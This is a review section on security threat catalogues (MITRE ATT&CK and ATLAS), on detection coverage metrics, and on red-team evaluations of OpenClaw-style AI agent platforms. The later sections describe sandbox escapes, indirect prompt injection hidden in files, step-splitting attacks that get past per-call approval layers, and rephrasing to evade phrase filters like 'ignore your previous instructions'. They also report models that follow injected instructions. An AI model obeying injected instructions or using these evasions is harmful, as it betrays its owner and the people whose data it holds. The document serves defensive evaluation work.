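### Do teams that use a catalogue build better defences?

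The most direct evidence would come from an experiment comparing teams that use a catalogue to defend an agent with teams that don't. A before-and-after study of a single team would also help. Nobody appears to have published either for AI agents. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, reviewed threat-modelling methods for systems built on generative AI and concluded that evaluations in real settings remain limited.

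They then ran a small study, applying three threat-modelling methods to one company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. One of the methods, ThreatFinderAI, draws on ATLAS and on OWASP's AI Exchange, a collection of AI security guidance. Seven of the company's developers read a report of the results and rated ThreatFinderAI highest on every question. When asked about the most valuable threats the methods had found, one developer mentioned data leaking through cloud services and added, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own."

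This is some evidence that structured methods reveal threats a team would otherwise overlook, but not much evidence for catalogues in particular. ThreatFinderAI found threats in four of the nine relevant categories on OWASP's list for language models, and a method called ADMIn, which unlike ThreatFinderAI has no link to outside knowledge bases, found threats in the same four. None of the methods identified supply chain vulnerabilities or excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power than it needs. ATLAS has entries for supply chain attacks, so a threat can be in the catalogue and still be missing from the threat model. The developers also rated a written report without having used the methods themselves, and the study did not test whether the system became harder to attack.

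The closest field evidence that threat modelling changes an organisation's defences comes from a 2017 study that did not involve AI. *The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018) describes the introduction of threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command, which protects the city government's computer systems. Twenty-five people, over a third of the workforce, completed the study, and none had applied a threat-modelling framework before.

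The method they learned, Center of Gravity, comes from nineteenth-century military strategy and does not use a technique catalogue. Each person identified the asset their work most depended on, what that asset needed to function, how those things could fail, and who or what might make them fail. They then wrote a plan to prevent those failures. The training took two hours, one in class and one applying the method to their own job.

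The 25 plans contained 147 measures. Participants judged that 33% were new to the organisation and another 31% would improve on something it already did. After 30 days, 21 of the 25 said they had put at least one of their measures into practice. By day 120 Cyber Command had introduced eight new kinds of control, and the researchers had data on the results of three:

| New control | Result over 120 days |
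|---|---|
| A second login step for 80 accounts | Stopped attempts to hijack five privileged accounts |
| 1,331 sensors on machines that nobody had monitored | Detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| A 24-hour trial that invited outside researchers to look for flaws | Found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server, which staff then fixed |

These results come from a working network, which is rare in threat modelling research. The evidence that the controls produced them is fairly solid, because Stevens and colleagues counted only what the new controls caught in places that previously lacked them.

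It is less clear that the method led to the controls, because the study had no comparison group and the participants were volunteers. They might have come up with many of the same ideas in two hours spent thinking about security with any method. There is also no total to compare the figure of 541 with. Sensors on unmonitored machines were likely to find something, and nobody knows how many attempts they missed.

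Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that most of the measures were ordinary. Cyber Command already followed the relevant compliance standards but still had not adopted these measures. Its staff had plenty of lists to work from, and ten participants said the method gave them a way to prioritise. A catalogue with a good ranking might also help staff prioritise, but this study did not test one.

How the organisation managed the follow-up may have mattered as much as the method. Within a week of the individual sessions, six participants had turned a wall of their main meeting room into a board of urgent priorities. The organisation worked through these in two-week periods and used the board to report progress to senior leaders. The developers surveyed by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues similarly wanted threats to go into their ticketing system with a clear owner.

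## In ordinary computer security, does covering more techniques mean detecting more attacks?

Companies were measuring their coverage of ATT&CK years before they had AI agents to protect, so the longest record of using this measure comes from ordinary laptops, servers and networks. None of that record involves AI agents, and nearly all of it is about detecting attacks rather than preventing them.

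Detection software on a company's machines records what programs do, such as starting other programs or opening network connections, and compares the records with a set of rules. Each rule describes a suspicious pattern, and a match can raise an alert for an analyst. Rule writers usually tag each rule with the ATT&CK technique it is meant to catch. Coverage here is the share of techniques with at least one rule.

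Many decisions depend on that figure. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals said they used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked. The paper also reports that 19 security vendors used ATT&CK in their advertising and that consultants audited clients' coverage. Insurers may eventually use coverage to set premiums.

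### What the rules cover

Virkud and colleagues examined whether coverage deserved this much trust. In October 2022 they collected the rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, and of Sigma, a public, volunteer-written collection. They compared the rules' tags with the then-current version of ATT&CK, which had 191 techniques.

| Ruleset | Tagged rules | Techniques with at least one rule | Coverage |
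|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% |

The commercial products all cover about half the catalogue, although Splunk has nearly twice as many rules as Elastic. The extra rules are mostly for techniques that already have some. Carbon Black has 142 rules for a single technique, running malicious code through a trusted program that comes with the operating system. That technique adds no more to the coverage figure than a technique with one rule, and between 10% and 13% of techniques, depending on the product, have just one.

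Some of the rules are also weak. Vendors give many of their rules a risk score that combines how likely an alert is to mean a real attack with how much damage the attack would do. When Virkud and colleagues removed the low- and medium-risk rules, coverage fell to 25–26%. A busy team may switch off or ignore the low-risk rules, so the lower figure is probably closer to what analysts act on.

A single narrow rule can be enough to mark a technique as covered. For example, one of Elastic's rules detects traffic on network port 26, which some mail servers use as an alternative to the standard port and which one family of malware uses to communicate with its operators. Elastic tags the rule as "Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol", a technique that includes many ways of sneaking data out over an unusual channel. The rule is reasonable, but an attacker who sent the data through port 27 would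 not trigger it, and the technique would still count as covered.

### Why nobody covers everything

None of the three commercial products had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques, or 28%. Virkud and colleagues read the catalogue's descriptions of these techniques and found three kinds of reason:

- The available ways of detecting the technique work badly. MITRE itself often warns that they would produce many false alarms.
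- The attack takes place somewhere the software can't see, such as on social media or on equipment other than the company's computers.
- Spotting the technique requires knowing what is normal at a particular company, which a vendor writing rules for thousands of customers does not know.

The second reason explains some of the emptiest parts of the matrix. Resource development, for instance, covers preparations such as buying a domain name, which an attacker finishes before touching the victim's machines. The three products together had rules for only two of its seven techniques.

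A team that aims for 100% coverage will therefore spend time on rules that can't work or that produce too many false alarms. For the same reason, Sigma's 79% coverage is less impressive than it first appears. Sigma covers 13 more techniques than the three commercial products combined, so its volunteers must have written rules for at least 13 of the 53 techniques that the vendors don't cover. Some of these may be useful rules that the vendors missed. But Virkud and colleagues found that low-priority rules inflated Sigma's coverage too, and vendors may serve their customers better by leaving out noisy rules.

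### The same threat under different labels

If a company's product has no rule for a technique and a competing product has one, a consultant might recommend buying the second product to fill the gap. The three products do seem to complement each other in this way. Of the 13 techniques under the "impact" tactic, which includes destroying data and disrupting services, 12 are covered by at least one product, but only one is covered by all three.

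Whether the purchase would help depends on whether the two vendors use the labels in the same way, and they often don't. Virkud and colleagues found 37 specific threats, such as a named piece of malware or a known software flaw, that at least two rulesets mentioned explicitly. Some of the rules detected overlapping behaviour but were labelled with different techniques and tactics. The researchers considered the competing labels equally valid. An attack often does several things at once, and one analyst may label what the attacker did while another labels the purpose.

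The company in the example may therefore already detect the attack under another number, and could pay for a second product that adds little. The opposite mistake, assuming it is protected when it isn't, is more dangerous. Vendors can claim that two products cover the same technique when only one detects the malware an attacker is using.

Virkud and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK is useful for explaining alerts but is a poor measure of what a product can detect. One of the vendors they studied supported this view after the researchers shared their results. The study is strong evidence that products with equal coverage figures can have very different sets of rules. It can't show how many attacks each product would catch, because the researchers read the rules but didn't run any attacks against them.

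### What happened when MITRE ran the attacks

MITRE has tested commercial security products against simulated attacks since 2018. In each round, vendors install their software on a test network and MITRE's staff imitate the methods of one or two real hacking groups. For each step of the attack, MITRE notes whether the product recorded anything and how fully it identified the activity. The lowest level of success, "telemetry", means that the product recorded the event but did not flag it as malicious. At the highest level, the product raises an alert that identifies the technique and its purpose.

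Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed four rounds of results in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*. One of their examples is CrowdStrike, a large security vendor, which claimed 100% detection across the 20 steps of the round that imitated the groups Carbanak and FIN7. Those 20 steps consisted of 174 smaller ones. CrowdStrike's product recorded 152 of the smaller steps and raised an alarm for 64.

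The same test therefore supports three quite different figures:

| What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|
| Detection claimed for each of the 20 steps | 100% |
| The product recorded the smaller step | 87% (152 of 174) |
| The product raised an alarm for the smaller step | 37% (64 of 174) |

Other vendors made similar claims. The 37% is a harsh measure, though, because a company doesn't need an alarm for every action an attacker takes. One early alarm that an analyst takes seriously may be enough to end the attack.

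For this reason, Shen and colleagues also drew each attack as a graph of causes and effects. In one attack from 2022, a Windows program loads a malicious file that then carries out the rest of the attack. A product that misses this event has trouble connecting the earlier steps with the later ones. Microsoft Word also loads a different malicious file during the attack. A plain count gives that event the same weight, although a product that misses it can still connect the rest of the chain.

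A count by technique would lose even more detail. The 174 smaller steps used only 46 techniques, so each technique appeared nearly four times on average. A product that recognised a technique once and missed it every other time would still count as covering it.

Even these results may overstate how well the products detect attacks. MITRE adds a "config change" note to any alert that appeared only after the vendor adjusted the product's settings for the test. A customer who left the settings alone might not have received that alert.

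### Counting the ways to perform a technique

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense released a more detailed measure in September 2026. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes the usual way of presenting coverage, a copy of the ATT&CK matrix with covered techniques in green and the rest in red. Feffer writes that two companies can both show a technique in green but have very different abilities to detect it.

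Her example is the scheduled task, a Windows feature that runs a program at a set time. Attackers use it to restart their software after a reboot. They can create the task with the command-line tool schtasks.exe, with the scripting language PowerShell, by editing the Windows Registry directly, or from a task definition in an XML file. All four methods fall under one ATT&CK number, T1053.005, but they leave different traces. A rule that detects only schtasks.exe will miss an attacker who edits the Registry.

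Each of these is a separate implementation. Implementation coverage is the share of a technique's known implementations that a team's rules can observe. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8. The old method would have given the technique a green square.

The center built its list of implementations from the examples in ATT&CK and from Atomic Red Team, a free library of small tests that each perform a technique. A language model turned this material into a standard format. The fraction depends on how thorough the list is. If an attacker invents a ninth method, the fraction stays at 2/8 until somebody adds that method to the list.

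Seeing an implementation is only part of the problem, so the center also uses two measures to score the quality of the signal a rule relies on.

**Robustness** is how hard the signal is for an attacker to avoid. *Summiting the Pyramid*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, sorts signals into levels of robustness. A file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, is on the lowest level because an attacker can change it by changing one byte of the file. The top level is for signals that are core to the technique, such as an event that the operating system logs whenever the technique is used. The score also depends on the data's source, since attackers can tamper with some logs more easily than others.

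**Precision** is how well a signal separates attacks from normal activity. More precise signals are often less robust. The hash of known malware is very precise, because no legitimate program shares it, but attackers can easily change it. A log entry for every new scheduled task is hard for attackers to avoid, but administrators and ordinary software routinely create such tasks too.

A team needs all three measures because each is easy to satisfy by itself. Suppose a company's machines create 10,000 scheduled tasks a day, and one of those tasks is malicious. A rule that flagged every new task would detect all eight implementations and be very hard to evade, but it would also produce 9,999 false alarms a day, so nobody would read its alerts.

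Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, describe analysts repeatedly adjusting rules to balance coverage against the volume of alerts. One Carbon Black rule is meant to detect attackers erasing Windows logs, but it excludes two patterns associated with legitimate software. Exceptions like these prevent many false alarms, but they may also let an attacker go undetected. The rule keeps its ATT&CK tag with or without the exceptions, so adding them doesn't change a coverage map.

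### Two case studies

In *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense applied its measure to 144 Sigma rules that use Windows security logs. It concluded that the rules' ATT&CK tags alone did not show how deep or how good the detection was. The tags were bound to fall short to some degree, because a technique counts as covered once it has one rule, however many implementations of the technique that rule misses.

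The second study, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Windows Security Case Study Part 2*, starts from a real attacker, Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that has kept long-term access to American critical infrastructure. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* attributes the group to the Chinese state. The group mostly avoids custom malware and uses the administrative tools already on its victims' machines. The study found that high technique coverage of the group's behaviour could hide gaps in implementation coverage, robustness and precision.

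Precision is a particular problem with an attacker like this, since each command may look like something an administrator would type. The group went undetected for more than 300 days at a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, according to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of press coverage of the attack. Adding rules for more techniques would not necessarily have helped. Separate research by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense on "ambiguous techniques", which look much the same whether an attacker or an employee performs them, concentrates instead on which logs supply enough context to tell the two apart. For each technique, it ranks log sources by qualities such as how much detail they record, how much noise they generate and how quickly they report (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2026).

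The center's calculator works out all three measures from the text of the rules, which is fast, but a well-written rule may still not work. Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* reports on a 2025 study by CardinalOps, a company that sells software for managing detection rules. The study found that in the average large company, 13% of rules could never trigger because of problems such as misconfigured data sources or missing log fields. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an analysis of 14,652 detections, of which 47% needed fixing. CardinalOps has an interest in finding broken rules, so its exact percentage deserves some caution, but a missing log field is an ordinary fault that running the attack would reveal immediately.

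### The reply from ATT&CK's defenders

Supporters of ATT&CK reply that all this criticism is about using it to score products, which it wasn't designed to do. MITRE created it to describe what attackers do in terms that different analysts could share. Its supporters argue that being a poor way to score products doesn't make it defective.

Much of this is right, and Virkud and colleagues agree with a good deal of it. They call ATT&CK invaluable for making sense of seemingly unrelated attacks. An analyst who gets an alert about port 26 may not know why it matters, but can learn from the ATT&CK tag that somebody could be smuggling data out. Similarly, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommends mapping to add context to reports about threats. ATT&CK can be useful in these ways even if the number of green squares is meaningless.

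Feffer also defends the coloured matrix, up to a point, as a useful picture of where a team has mapped its rules. The red squares are more useful than the green ones, because a team that sees a green square may not look further. A red square means the team has no rule mapped to that technique, which gives it a specific question to investigate, even if it finds that another rule catches the attack under a different label or that no software could detect it.

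But MITRE bears more responsibility than this reply suggests. Its evaluations summarise each product with figures that include "analytic coverage", and 12 of the 19 vendors' advertisements that Virkud and colleagues found were about those evaluations. MITRE's guidelines do tell readers to examine the detailed results, which the advertisements mostly omit. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) counts the rules for each ATT&CK technique in four public collections, including MITRE's own. A reader could easily assume that the collection with the longest column is the best.

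Virkud and colleagues asked MITRE to do more to guide how people use ATT&CK, and MITRE has since moved in that direction. In October 2025 it replaced the detection notes in ATT&CK with more structured detection strategies and analytics, and it introduced the implementation measure eleven months later. By building that measure, MITRE conceded the critics' main point, since it would have had little reason to do so if technique coverage already showed how well a team could detect attacks.

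Covering more techniques probably means detecting somewhat more attacks, if only because a team with no rules detects nothing. None of these studies measured how strong the relationship is. They show that a team can raise its coverage without detecting more attacks. They also show that it can detect more attacks with the same coverage, for example by detecting six implementations of a technique instead of two.

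### How much of this applies to AI agents

The problem that one technique can be implemented in many ways also applies to agents, and is probably worse there, because an attacker can write injected instructions in almost any wording or language. A filter that looks for the phrase "ignore your previous instructions" is like a rule that looks for a file hash. An attacker can evade the filter by rephrasing, as researchers who reword attacks on language models have repeatedly found.

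Low precision is also a problem with AI agents. An agent that has been tricked into emailing a document uses the same mail tool, account and permissions as an agent whose owner asked it to send one, so the log entries could be identical apart from the recipient. A hijacked agent resembles Volt Typhoon, which also works with tools the victim has already installed.

MITRE and OpenClaw's maintainers have already labelled the same weaknesses with different ATLAS entries. Detection rules for agents are also appearing. Agent Threat Rules, which Sigma lists among the projects that use or integrate Sigma rules, offers an open format for detecting threats to AI agents. If its users start counting how many ATLAS techniques they cover, they will have the same trouble interpreting the total.

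The comparison with AI agents is less exact, partly because ordinary software is more predictable than a language model. If an attacker creates a scheduled task by editing the Registry, Windows does much the same thing each time, so a rule that catches the method today should catch it tomorrow. A count such as "2 of 8 implementations covered" therefore makes sense. Language models, and filters that use them, can respond differently to the same input from run to run. If a filter stops a certain email nine times out of ten, neither "covered" nor "not covered" describes it, and the attacker can send the email again. For agents, each implementation needs a success rate, which can only be measured by running the attack many times.

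The other difference favours the defenders of agents. The evidence from ordinary networks is mostly about detecting attacks, and prevention can succeed where detection fails. The attackers at the Littleton utility stayed hidden for most of a year, but they never reached the systems that control its electricity and water, because the utility had separated those from its office network. Underhill (2026) likewise reports in *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* that companies' defences are improving overall while detection still lags.

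Many of the most useful controls for agents prevent attacks. If an agent has no way to send anything out, no wording of a request can make it do so. One such control can defeat thousands of implementations of a technique at once, which a detection rule rarely does, so covering a technique could mean more for an agent than for a laptop.

Marking a technique as covered could also mean very little, because an attacker can usually carry it out by more than one route. In OpenClaw's own threat model, data can leave in a web request, in a message, or through the code of a malicious skill. A team that requires the owner's approval for messages has dealt with only one of these routes, but could still mark exfiltration as covered. Feffer's fraction would be more informative here if the team counted routes, since an agent has a limited number of them, whereas nobody can list every possible wording.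 The team would record 1 of 3, and would still need to measure how often an attacker can get the owner to approve the message.

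## How well do agent platforms resist when catalogue techniques are run against them?

In the spring of 2026, two research teams attacked running OpenClaw agents. Both used MITRE's catalogues to decide what to try, wrote tasks to fit the categories, and counted how many the agents carried out.

### Six models on one platform

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, wrote 47 scenarios in six categories based on ATLAS and ATT&CK:

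- disguised commands
- escapes from the agent's sandbox
- indirect prompt injection
- supply chain attacks and misuse of trusted tools
- attacks on the agent's memory and the computer's resources
- privilege escalation, which means gaining more power over the computer than the agent should have

All 47 scenarios were run on OpenClaw with each of six backbone models, and every tool call was logged. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest defence rate, at 83%, and DeepSeek V3.2 the lowest, at 17%. The platform and scenarios were the same each time, so most of that gap must come from the models.

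OpenClaw has a sandbox and an approval system, although Shan and colleagues describe it as having no built-in security constraints. Neither feature restricts commands in the standard setup, so an attack usually failed only if the model refused to carry it out.

The most quoted result is that the agents stopped only 17% of sandbox escapes, or three of 18 attempts. The attempts came from three scenarios, each tested on six models. In one, the agent has to follow a file path that leads out of its folder. In another, it opens a system log directly, and in the third it reads a shortcut inside the folder that points to a file outside.

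We can also learn little about OpenClaw's Docker sandbox from those results. The "sandbox" in the baseline test was a designated folder, and the test software logged but did not block commands that reached outside it. The 17% therefore measures how often a model refused a request to open a file. Most of the models did not identify the requests as suspicious, and the requests looked like ordinary file access. Shan and colleagues sensibly recommend enforcing the boundary with a container or a virtual machine, which would work whether or not the model detected a problem.

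Indirect prompt injection was tested with only one scenario, a request to summarise a file that contained hidden instructions to steal data. Claude and Qwen refused the hidden instructions, while Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek followed them. GPT 5.3 Codex behaved differently in the two test conditions.

### Adding an approval step

The second condition added a layer of software that intercepts each tool call before it runs. The layer has a list of commands known to be safe, a check for hidden intent such as encoded commands, a library of risky patterns such as reading private keys, and a rule against using high-risk tools outside a sandbox. It combines the results into a risk level. Low-risk calls run automatically and critical ones are refused by default. For calls in between, the layer can pause until a person approves, and it refuses the call if nobody responds. The tests used the strictest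 setting, which asks for approval for calls of medium risk or higher.

| Backbone model | Defence rate without the layer | Attacks that got through | Of those, stopped with the layer | Defence rate with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 8 | 4 | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 15 | 2 | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 24 | 8 | 66.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 34 | 2 | 31.9% |
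| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 36 | 1 | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 39 | 1 | 19.1% |

Claude by itself had already stopped most of the attacks counted in the headline figure of 91.5%. With DeepSeek, the strictest setting still let 38 of the 47 attacks through. The layer checks each tool call separately, so it can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps. It also has trouble with shortcut files, because the text of the command doesn't show where the shortcut leads.

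Oddly, the same layer stopped half of the attacks that got past Claude but only one of the 39 that got past DeepSeek. Shan and colleagues suggest that models with moderate security benefit most from an extra filter. Some of the added blocks may instead have come from the model itself, refusing on the second run what it had accepted on the first. GPT 5.3 Codex, which gained the most from the layer, is also the model whose behaviour changed between runs in the injection scenario. Repeating each scenario many times would distinguish the two explanations, but Shan and colleagues report no such repeats.

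The pattern checks took less than 50 milliseconds per tool call, which is unnoticeable beside the two to five seconds the model usually needs for each turn. Interruptions are a bigger burden on the owner, but Shan and colleagues didn't measure how many approvals a normal day's work would need. They also leave tests with human approvers to future work, so the 91.5% figure doesn't account for owners who approve many harmless commands and then start approving without reading.

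### Six platforms and thirteen attack stages

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested more platforms in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*. They wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories based on ATT&CK's tactics and ran them on OpenClaw and five related commercial products: MaxClaw (MiniMax), ArkClaw (Volcano Engine), KimiClaw (Moonshot AI), AutoClaw (Zhipu AI) and QClaw (Tencent).

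The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better. The number of cases is in brackets.

| Category | MaxClaw | OpenClaw | ArkClaw | KimiClaw | AutoClaw | QClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (14) | 50% | 71% | 50% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Resource development (14) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 57% | 71% | 57% |
| Initial access (11) | 0% | 18% | 9% | 27% | 64% | 27% |
| Execution (12) | 17% | 0% | 58% | 50% | 42% | 33% |
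| Persistence (20) | 0% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Privilege escalation (10) | 10% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Defence evasion (28) | 18% | 14% | 36% | 29% | 57% | 36% |
| Credential access (14) | 7% | 0% | 21% | 14% | 57% | 86% |
| Discovery (29) | 48% | 55% | 76% | 69% | 76% | 83% |
| Lateral movement (12) | 0% | 8% | 8% | 67% | 25% | 67% |
| Collection (11) | 9% | 9% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 55% |
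| Exfiltration (15) | 0% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 13% | 80% |
| Impact (15) | 13% | 20% | 20% | 33% | 27% | 13% |
| **All cases (205)** | **16%** | **19%** | **30%** | **41%** | **50%** | **55%** |

Most of these columns can't show whether the platform or the model made the difference, because the products ran on different models. OpenClaw's column is for GPT-5.4 mini, while QClaw used Claude Sonnet 4 and AutoClaw used GLM-4.6V. But Wang and colleagues also ran OpenClaw on Kimi K2.5, the model that KimiClaw uses, which gives two cleaner comparisons:

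| Successful attacks | OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw, Kimi K2.5 | KimiClaw, Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral movement | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Resource development | 0 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Execution | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Credential access | 0 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Exfiltration | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All cases | 40 of 205 | 50 of 205 | 84 of 205 |

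Changing the model on OpenClaw added 10 successful attacks, and changing the platform while keeping Kimi K2.5 added 34. The platforms differed most on lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others on the same network), where attacks succeeded 8.33% of the time on OpenClaw and 66.67% on KimiClaw. KimiClaw did better on exfiltration, where it stopped all 15 attacks.

Wang and colleagues think KimiClaw's higher rates come from its deeper use of tools, its ability to sustain long tasks and its more permissive settings. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by switching these features on and off. The two platforms may also have run on machines with different software installed, which could affect whether an attack worked.

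One clearer difference is that KimiClaw's web interface refuses to send messages that contain certain sensitive terms, such as the location of a system's password file. This may have stopped some attacks before they reached the model. But the filter checks what the user types, so it would probably miss the same terms in a web page that the agent reads.

### One set of categories, many levels of resistance

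Mapping a system to a catalogue records which attacks are relevant to it, but not how often they succeed. A team could map OpenClaw and KimiClaw to the same 13 categories and get identical results, with lateral movement listed as a threat to both, even though attackers who tried it would succeed eight times as often on KimiClaw. Shan and colleagues ran one list of scenarios against six models on the same platform, and the highest defence rate was almost five times the lowest. An attack's success depends on what the model agrees to do, which tools the platform gives it and what checks a command has to pass, and the catalogue covers none of these.

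The catalogue was still useful because it supplied the test plan. Without the categories, KimiClaw's result would be a single figure of 41%, and its developers wouldn't know that it had stopped every exfiltration attempt but only four of the 12 lateral movement attempts. Shared categories also show that QClaw and AutoClaw have different weaknesses despite similar overall rates. QClaw leaks credentials and data, while AutoClaw is worse at preventing privilege escalation.

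Test plans based on the same catalogues aren't necessarily equivalent. Two teams tested OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 within weeks of each other, using scenarios based on MITRE's catalogues. It stopped 13 of 47 attacks (28%) in Shan and colleagues' test and 155 of 205 (76%) in Wang and colleagues' test. Depending on which paper they read, an owner could conclude that this combination is nearly defenceless or fairly safe.

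The teams may have used different versions of OpenClaw or judged success differently. But much of the gap probably comes from the tasks, since there are many ways to implement each technique and each team chose its own. A vendor who advertises a 76% defence rate "against ATT&CK" tells buyers very little unless they can see the tasks.

### Whose instructions count as an attack?

Most of Shan and colleagues' prompts are direct requests from the user, such as to delete files, create a scheduled job or show the computer's network settings, and the model passes if it doesn't comply. Only one of the 47 scenarios places the malicious instructions in a file the agent reads. Many of Wang and colleagues' cases are also direct instructions.

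This matters because OpenClaw's maintainers treat the owner as trusted. An agent should list the running programs when its owner asks, but if a stranger's email makes it send that list to the stranger, that is a serious security failure. A model can be good at refusing harmful requests from its user and poor at ignoring instructions in an email, or the reverse, and a combined rate hides this difference.

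Direct requests are still worth testing, because an attacker might take over the owner's messaging account or an employee might misuse a company's agent. But those tests should be scored separately from prompt injection tests. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a document describing the model's safety tests) does this, with one section on malicious users and another on prompt injection.

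Results can also depend heavily on how a test defines an attack. The card's test of coding agents includes requests to run network reconnaissance tools, and counts them as sensitive but permitted requests that the model should help with. Mythos 5.1 helped with 98.4% of the requests in that group. Wang and colleagues count similar behaviour as a successful attack, so the same behaviour could score well on Anthropic's test and badly on theirs.

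Wang and colleagues include reconnaissance and discovery because attackers gather information before they do damage. These two categories make up 43 of the 205 cases and account for many of the successes. Without them, the attack success rate falls from 20% to 9% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini, from 24% to 15% for OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5, and from 41% to 31% for KimiClaw. The platforms are safer than the headline rates suggest, but the gap between OpenClaw and KimiClaw on the same model remains and is a little larger in relative terms.

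Some other features of the two studies limit what the rates can show:

- **Few cases per category.** With 12 cases of lateral movement, one more success raises the rate by eight percentage points. Wang and colleagues report just over 1,200 rounds of interaction, which is about what six platforms would produce if each case ran once.
- **Inconsistent labels.** Wang and colleagues give scanning a local network for live machines as an example of lateral movement on OpenClaw and of discovery on KimiClaw.
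- **Simulated actions.** Shan and colleagues intercepted requests to outside servers and redirected writes to system folders. This was a sensible precaution, and it still shows what the agent tried to do. On a real computer, a firewall or a missing permission might have stopped some of those attempts.
- **No score for usefulness.** A model that refused every request would have a perfect defence rate, and neither study reports how well the agents did ordinary work.

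These limitations make the individual percentages poor estimates of how often a real attacker would succeed, but they do not account for the range of 17% to 83% across models on identical scenarios.

### Later tests of OpenClaw-style agents

Researchers fixed several of these problems later in the year. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) has 100 tasks on indirect prompt injection, compared with one in Shan and colleagues' work, and another 100 on malicious skills. *SafeClawBench* (2026) has 600 invented cases, 100 for each of six attack types, including memory poisoning and instructions hidden in tool results. It separates harm in what the model writes from harm seen in audit evidence or in a sandbox. A model that agrees to leak a file but fails to do so would count as harmful only on the first measure. The benchmark is a stress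 test for comparing models, so its rates aren't estimates of how common successful attacks are.

The test environment can also change the result. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) introduces the OpenClaw-IPI benchmark, in which the tools really run and the test software checks the tools' records to see whether the attack worked. The agent chooses its own tools, the malicious text appears only once, and the system prompt warns the agent to expect such text. In an older benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the tools return prewritten answers, and the released code for one attack puts the attacker's tool into every stage of the task. This makes the attack look more successful than it would against an agent that could ignore that tool.

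*AutoRedClaw* (October 2026) measured both usefulness and attack success across several models and platforms, including OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code resisted attacks better than platforms such as OpenClaw, but its attack success rate was still above 20%, and it completed noticeably less ordinary work. Some of its extra security may come from doing less, so an owner comparing the two would need both figures.

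*Conartist* (November 2026) also uses OWASP's list for agents as a test plan, organising 576 attacks on OpenClaw agents under eight of its categories. The attacks are built from 80 ordinary user tasks and 30 attacker goals, such as changing security settings or corrupting long-term memory. One attack, StepJack, breaks the attacker's goal into steps that each look harmless, so an approval layer that judges each tool call separately would struggle to catch it.

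### Rates for newer models

The models in the spring tests are no longer the strongest available. Anthropic's September card gives detailed results for Fable 5.1, starting with a benchmark run by Gray Swan, which organises public prompt injection competitions. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from competition entries because they worked on several models.

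A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of at least one success. After 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. All of these attacks were indirect injections, so the results are more relevant to an OpenClaw owner's main worry than the spring results are. The comparison between companies is less exact because Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, whose safeguards may differ.

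Attack success rates depend heavily on which attacks are in the benchmark. In July, The Decoder reported a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, while Anthropic's September card gives a rate of 4.8% for the same model. By then, the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's reporting had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, which probably accounts for much of the increase.

Changing the attacker made a far bigger difference. For coding tasks, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through practice. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, trained for longer on a wider range of attacks. The last column shows results with probes added, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

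| Model, with extended thinking | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

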